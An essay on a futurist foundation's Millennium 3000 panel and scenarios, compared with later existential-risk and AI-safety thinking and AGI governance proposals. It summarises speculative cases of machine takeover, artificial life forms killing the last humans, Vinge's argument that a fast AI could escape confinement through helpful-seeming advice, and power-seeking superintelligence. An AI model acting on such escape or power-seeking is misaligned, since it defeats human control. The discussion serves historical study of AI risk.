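None of the 19 factors dealt with machines that think for themselves. "Increasing intelligence" concerned people's ability, alone or together, to deal with unexpected problems. "Conscious technology" meant artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and other fields combining to produce "technologically augmented human beings", so its score of 47.0 is not a score for artificial intelligence. One member, answering the question about extraterrestrials, wrote that contact with a truly alien intelligence on Earth, meaning AI, was possibly imminent and much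 more important.

The form also asked what would happen over 100, 500 and 1,000 years. The entries below are individual replies that the panel did not vote on.

| Horizon | Increasing intelligence | Conscious technology |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Everyone becomes more intelligent; self-copying intelligent devices reach homes by 2030 and battlefields by 2050; no change | Several jumps in intelligence within 50 years; better aids for disabled people; weapons |
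| 500 years | People understand the brain better but are not much more intelligent; a "singularity" in human networks | A computer mind in an android; implants for young thrill-seekers; a new civilisation |
| 1,000 years | Drugs improve healthy minds; extraterrestrials or new discoveries change what people mean by intelligence | Artificial humans are hard to tell from natural ones; "unimaginable change" |

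These replies contradict each other too much to form a forecast. Two of them, perhaps by the same person, make the more useful point that the next hundred years would be the key period for policy on conscious technology, and that by 500 years policy would be "well and truly dead". Another member said intelligence does not imply wisdom or morality, and noted that many of Hitler's SS had doctorates. Endel Tulving later raised a similar doubt at the 2005 workshop.

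The form also included a question about important but unlikely consequences. One person suggested that a computer mind might begin to control human beings and perhaps eliminate them. Another asked what would happen if people forgot how to repair their machines. Some of the panel had therefore thought of such outcomes, but they were answering a question about unlikely ones.

One commentator doubted that the whole exercise was possible, writing that machines would reach human intelligence within a few decades and quickly pass it by several orders of magnitude. The commentator compared looking much beyond that point to "blue-green algae trying to predict the future of apes". This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about the year 3000, but it is still worth thinking about the decades before such machines arrive, when people can decide how to build them.

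### Space settlement as insurance

Both founders came from the space industry, but the panel was not very enthusiastic about leaving Earth. Space migration came fifteenth in the index, and only two factors scored lower for importance.

Supporters of space colonisation valued it as insurance. One wrote that colonies would make humanity immune to many physical and social "extinction events". A second writer disagreed, saying that people would be best off on Earth for much more than a thousand years, and asked whether it was ethical to pay for a minority to escape. A third wondered what would happen if only the United States wanted colonies and everyone else preferred to spend the money on preventing famine.

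A space colony would protect humanity from extinction only if it could survive without supplies from Earth. The questionnaire therefore specified "autonomous, independent communities". Such a colony could survive an asteroid strike or an epidemic on Earth. It would offer much less protection from hostile machines, which could travel through space more easily than people can.

### The scenarios

Glenn and Gordon used the replies to write six short stories about the next thousand years. They said they did not claim to know what would happen by 3000. The panel did not choose the plots or rate how likely they were, but it commented on drafts of all six stories, so readers can separate its judgments from the fiction. Two of the stories, about time travel and the search for extraterrestrials, have little to do with machines as a threat.

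In Gordon's "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire", robots start out doing dull and dangerous jobs. By 2200 there are more than 100 million, able to repair and copy themselves. In 2235 most of them join a common network, which their users welcome as a cheap way to make each robot more capable. Each robot then knows whatever the others know. They become teachers, politicians and artists, and pity the humans who cannot keep up. When resources run short, the robots get most of them because they use them more efficiently. Gordon describes people losing their place, but no attack by the robots.

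Around 2500 humans rebel. "Cyber commandos" study the robots' weaknesses and, over three generations, take away their ability to copy themselves. Humans regain control, but by 3000 nearly all of them have been altered. Most are cyborgs, with manufactured parts and modified genes.

One panel member asked whether robots more intelligent than humans would fall for the commandos' plan. This is a serious objection, because Gordon explains the robots' rise in detail and attributes their defeat mostly to human ingenuity, secrecy and distraction. Another said robots would not evolve unless their owners allowed unplanned changes in the design, and saw no reason for owners to do so. That is less convincing, since owners who want better robots might well let them improve themselves, just as owners in the story accept the network.

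A panel member also submitted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society depended on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. The machines would not need to seize power. Gordon's rebellion partly avoids this problem because it stops the robots multiplying but leaves the existing ones running.

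In Glenn's "The Great Divides", humanity splits over technology. "Standard humans" reject much of it and live in zones that international agreements set aside to preserve the human genome. "Con-techs" merge with machines, and most eventually leave Earth. The con-techs also create artificial life forms, one of which hunts down microscopic weapons left behind by terrorists. Its success encourages them to make more, which humans can no longer control or understand. The standard humans survive because the con-techs respect their search for enlightenment and, people believe, because the artificial life forms keep the peace.

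The standard humans could not enforce either protection. A panel member thought more advanced beings would regard standard humans as dangerous and get rid of them, as people would gladly get rid of mosquitoes.

Nobody is saved in Glenn's "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix". Terrorists use stolen radioactive waste, which sets off small nuclear wars. Poisons made with biotechnology and nanotechnology ruin much of Europe and Asia, and migrants flee to Africa and the Americas. Criminal networks in the United States release microscopic agents designed to kill particular genetic groups, then lose control of the agents. Self-copying machines then turn large areas into a grey wasteland because social turmoil keeps interrupting the signals meant to restrain them. The interrupted signals are the most useful detail in the story, because they are a safety system that fails in the kind of crisis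 where people need it most.

Survivors create artificial life forms to manage food, water and energy. These restore some order, but disease continues and many people retreat into drugs and cybersex. By the twenty-fourth century humans are extinct. Glenn suggests that the artificial life forms may have seen the last survivors as dangerous and killed them.

The ending seems to have become darker as Glenn revised it. In the first round, a panel member imagined humanity disappearing as a biological species through "transcendence/assimilation" into a system of robots, computers and networks. Glenn's draft kept the idea that humans evolved into such a system. A reader of the draft then predicted that intelligent computers would see humans as the only threat to their security, and that "we will not know what hit us". In the final version, the machines may kill people "before they knew what hit them".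 Glenn probably took the killing from this reader's comment. Other readers disagreed. One asked where machines would get a need for self-preservation, and another asked why the disasters would not simply send people back to the Stone Age.

Glenn's optimistic story, "Still Alive at 3000", contains many of the same weapons. Humanity survives through foresight, countermeasures and global codes of ethics backed by military force. Countries that allow parents to enhance their children's intelligence also require treatment of genes that influence compassion. Sixty billion people live on Earth and in space. Panel members asked how people had agreed on the codes and what had improved their foresight, which are the hardest parts of the problem. One also thought terrorists would lack the infrastructure to make such advanced weapons and would find oil and fertiliser more effective.

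Several readers complained that technology drove every plot and that social and spiritual change only followed from it. One asked whether all the authors were American and whether any were women.

The writer Rosaleen Love contributed a story in which robots develop ethics of their own. Robot economists run the world trade talks of 2050 under the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The economists take this as authority to raise living standards in developing countries. Love presents the change as moral growth, but it also lets machines gain power over an economy while obeying their rules.

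## How does this work relate to later thinking on existential risk and AI safety?

The foundation's guests raised several questions that researchers on existential risk later took up, but there is no good evidence that those researchers got them from the foundation. When it held its first workshop in November 1998, writers with no known connection to it were already arguing that machines might end the human era within decades. The few links that exist mostly show ideas about machine intelligence reaching the foundation's circle from outside.

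### Vinge and Bostrom

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the best-known early argument about superhuman intelligence at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would be able to create it within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. A machine better than people at designing machines could design its successor, which could then design a better one. Vinge called this point a "singularity" because he thought the old ways of predicting human affairs would stop working there. He thought human extinction was one possible result.

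Vinge doubted that people could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have years to devise helpful advice that would also let him escape. People could ignore all of the machine's advice, but then they would have little reason to build it. Vinge also doubted built-in rules like Asimov's, because competitors would want to build a machine without them that performed better.

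Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, went further in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He called sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. "Shrieks" and "whimpers" are futures in which humanity's advanced successors achieve only a small part of what would be worth having, or gradually lose it.

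Bostrom listed the bangs in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, well above asteroids. His example was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The machine needs no malice or wish to survive to do this, which answers a Millennium 3000 panelist's question about where machines would get a need for self-preservation. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

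### People, citations and money

Three organisations did much to build the later field. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, and soon turned to the problem of making one safe. The Lifeboat Foundation followed in 2002. Its president, Eric Klien, set it up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to protect humanity from global catastrophes, according to the foundation's *Advisory Board*. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, at first for only three years, according to its *FHI Final Report*. It closed in 2024.

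No known grant, shared officer or acknowledgement links the Foundation For the Future to any of them. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a grant of $1,632,000 from the technology writer James Martin in 2005 to start the Oxford institute, and later much larger sums from the Open Philanthropy Project, but it does not list the foundation as a donor. Several early gifts, including one of $300,000, came from private donors whom Bostrom does not name. Kistler could have been one of them, but nothing suggests that he was.

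A full comparison of the foundation's guest lists with the boards of the three organisations might still find a shared name. A match with Lifeboat would prove little, because its advisory boards now have more than 3,000 members and some overlap with a futurist institute is likely.

The dates are also evidence against the Foundation having had a large influence. In 1997, Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, which supported using technology to improve human abilities. He published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1998. Both came before the first Humanity 3000 seminar.

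The evidence is better that somebody close to the later field read the foundation's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's website reposted The Millennium Project's *Millennium 3000 Scenarios* (2000), with a note that the foundation had co-operated in the original publication. A comment with the stories, probably Kurzweil's own, praised their treatment of "nonbiological intelligence" but predicted that the changes would arrive much earlier. Kurzweil later joined Lifeboat's scientific advisory board and helped to start the Singularity Institute's annual conference. None of this shows that the scenarios changed his mind, since he had already published his own forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999.

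Thinkers outside the foundation probably had some influence on its work too. One member of the Millennium 3000 panel used the word "singularity", which Vinge had made popular. Allen Tough, who edited the foundation's book on contact with extraterrestrials, urged scientists searching for extraterrestrial intelligence to study "cutting-edge thinking" about AI and robotics. He recommended Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Bill Joy, among others.

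### Steven Dick's change of view

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick, one of Tough's contributors, later wrote a good deal about intelligent machines. In *Cosmic Humanity*, a chapter in the foundation's 2000 book, he predicted that humans would spread to the stars over the next thousand years. He mentioned robotic intelligence briefly, as a technology that would change "only the details" of that expansion. He ended by warning that human folly might cut history short, and named atomic weapons and genetic engineering as dangers.

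Three years later, Dick (2003) argued in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* that most intelligence in the universe may be artificial. He reasoned that other civilisations could be billions of years older than ours, and that culture changes so much faster than biology that it can transform a civilisation within a few thousand years. He also proposed the Intelligence Principle, which holds that any society that can increase its intelligence will do so, or fail to "at its own peril". He concluded that a civilisation passes through a stage of cyborgs and becomes fully artificial after about a thousand years with computers.

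The Intelligence Principle is the weakest step in Dick's argument. He admitted that moral objections might slow the process and that nobody had a reliable theory of how cultures evolve, but he expected the objections to weaken over time. That is plausible where societies compete, but less so for a single civilisation that agrees to stop. A civilisation that destroys itself first would never reach the artificial stage.

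Dick's 2003 paper cites four chapters from Tough's book, including Dick's own, and uses one by the astronomer Ray Norris for an estimate of how old other civilisations might be. The foundation's publishing therefore contributed to later work on postbiological intelligence, though the paper does not credit the foundation for the idea. Dick took the argument about machines mainly from Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler. He was writing for people who search for extraterrestrials, and he did not discuss how to make AI safe.

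### Jerome Glenn's campaign

Glenn's career is the clearest link between the foundation's projects and present-day AI policy. He was the principal author of three of the Millennium 3000 scenarios. He still runs the Millennium Project and now campaigns for international control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in most kinds of mental work.

Glenn chairs an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents whose advice does not bind the Assembly. According to Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, the panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. The panel wants the Assembly to hold a session on AGI, and in October 2025 Glenn reported that the panel was arranging to brief member states.

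In January 2026 Jerome Glenn (2026), in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance*, asked for four things:

1. An observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments.
2. An international system for certifying that an AGI is secure, does not deceive people and is aligned with human values.
3. A UN convention with tiers of risk and "red lines" that developers may not cross.
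4. A study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

He wanted national licensing and the agency in place before anyone releases an AGI on the internet. He described a trap in which each company believes it is more responsible than its rivals, feels a moral duty to build AGI first, and cuts corners to do so. He also compared present AI to a young child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult whom the parents no longer control, so the time to shape it is before it grows up. The comparison is right about timing but makes the task seem too easy, because children are much like their parents, while the makers of a machine cannot assume that it will learn values as a child does.

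Glenn himself pointed out the main weakness of the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is that uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code. Creating a similar agency for AGI after a feasibility study might well take too long. The atomic agency opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and Glenn cited a forecast that AGI could arrive within three to five years of 2025. The licensing that individual countries can begin on their own therefore looks like the more urgent part of his plan.

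It is hard to say how much of this Glenn owes to the foundation, which his 2026 essay does not mention. His fear that AGI might seek power to carry out whatever aims it has is a standard argument in AI safety, which Bostrom set out in 2012. The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* also quotes a warning from Bostrom. Glenn's method, however, resembles his earlier work with Gordon, when they questioned a panel about the year 3000. For a recent book, he put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts and assessed 40 possible regulations. A paper on the Lifeboat Foundation's website about the campaign for a UN session names Glenn as a contributor, which connects him with one of the three later organisations, though about twenty-five years after the scenarios.

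### How the ideas compare

The foundation's standard period was a thousand years. Vinge wrote about the next few decades, and people who work on AI safety now often write about the next few years. This focus on the near term can come from concern for the distant future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, if all future lives count equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. In his argument, action in the coming century matters because of its effect on the distant future. The foundation's organisers seldom made this connection. Inayatullah listed the survival of the species as one of several questions that the early meetings explored, alongside whether science would reduce human ignorance or increase it.

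The two groups also counted different things as a loss. Judge's comments on Laetus in Praesens describe the Humanity 3000 events as being about humanity's long-term survival. By that standard, a comfortable society that lasted for ever without developing would be a success, but Bostrom would call it a crunch. If machines replaced people, Bostrom's answer would depend on what the machines went on to achieve. Dick was willing to call artificial descendants part of humanity, and the panel member who asked whether chosen replacement counts as destruction had found the same difficulty. Bostrom's definition deals with the question, but it relies on a large value judgement that many people at the Humanity 3000 meetings would have rejected, that failing to become something more than human could be a catastrophe.

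The foundation brought together people who disagreed and let them vote, or helped others average their scores. Bostrom gave reasons for each risk and ranked the risks himself. Readers can check his reasons one at a time, which they can't do with an average score, but the ranking was one philosopher's judgement and nobody from a poor country had a say in it. The difference in method has since narrowed; in 2014 Bostrom himself published a survey of expert opinion on AI.

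The difference over machines' aims is greater. Foundation guests discussed ethics for new life forms, and Rosaleen Love's story for the questionnaire showed how robots could gain power while obeying Asimov's laws. But the surviving accounts contain no serious attempt to work out how a builder could give a machine safe aims and keep them safe as it becomes more capable. It was already possible to work on this question in 2000. Dick notes that in 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway had proposed keeping intelligent machines less able than people and destroying them or wiping their memories at intervals. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to design a machine that would want to remain benevolent even when it could rewrite itself, a problem nobody has yet solved reliably.

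### Scores and probabilities

The Millennium 3000 panel ranked control over destructive forces eighth of nineteen factors, whereas experts now more often give a probability of disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over, and called this a wild guess. That same year Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, described a "San Francisco consensus" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within three to five years. By AGI he meant a system as clever as the best human mathematician, physicist or writer.

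Larger surveys give lower figures than Hinton's. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI.

| Source | Year | What the number describes | Period | Result |
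|---|---|---|---|---|
| The philosopher John Leslie | 1996 | Chance that civilisation ends | 500 years | 30% |
| Millennium 3000 panel | 2000 | Plausibility of controlling destructive forces | 1,000 years | 2.891 out of 5 |
| Bostrom | 2002 | Chance of an existential disaster from any cause | None stated | At least 25% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Chance of extinction or similar through AI | None stated | 5% (median) |
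| Hinton | 2025 | Chance that AI takes over | None stated | 10–20% |

Nobody can turn the panel's score into a probability of disaster. A 3 on its scale meant "reasonably plausible", which could have meant a 30 percent chance to one member and 60 percent to another. Even if the panel had given a probability of control, we could not calculate the probability of destruction from it, because humanity might fail to control a danger and survive by luck. The panel also scored all destructive forces together, including asteroids and nuclear weapons, while Hinton was talking only about AI.

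The period an estimate covers also makes a large difference. If Leslie's 30 percent were spread evenly over the five centuries, the risk would be about 51 percent over a thousand years (1 − 0.7²) but only 0.7 percent over the next ten. A figure with no period, like Hinton's, cannot be converted this way.

The panel's ranking is therefore best read as a record of what interested a group of futurists in 2000.

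### The argument about eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ideals behind AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other prejudices came with them. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces their 2024 paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres say that developers use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested properly.

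James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already answered an earlier version of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that it lumps together movements that contradict each other and ignores a long left-wing tradition of hoping for better lives through technology. The origin of an idea also does not determine whether a machine is dangerous. The machine Vinge imagined would be just as hard to confine whatever earlier futurists had believed.

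But Gebru and Torres are right that the subjects overlap. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among its possible "crunches", a topic the foundation made a standing question for its workshops. Bostrom gave it little weight, because IQ scores were rising and he expected genetic technology to overtake any such slow change.

The foundation does not seem to come up in this debate. Kistler's donations to the Pioneer Fund would give critics a more direct link between futurism and organised eugenics than most other examples. But the donations would be poor evidence about the motives for building AGI, since the foundation is not known to have funded any work on it.
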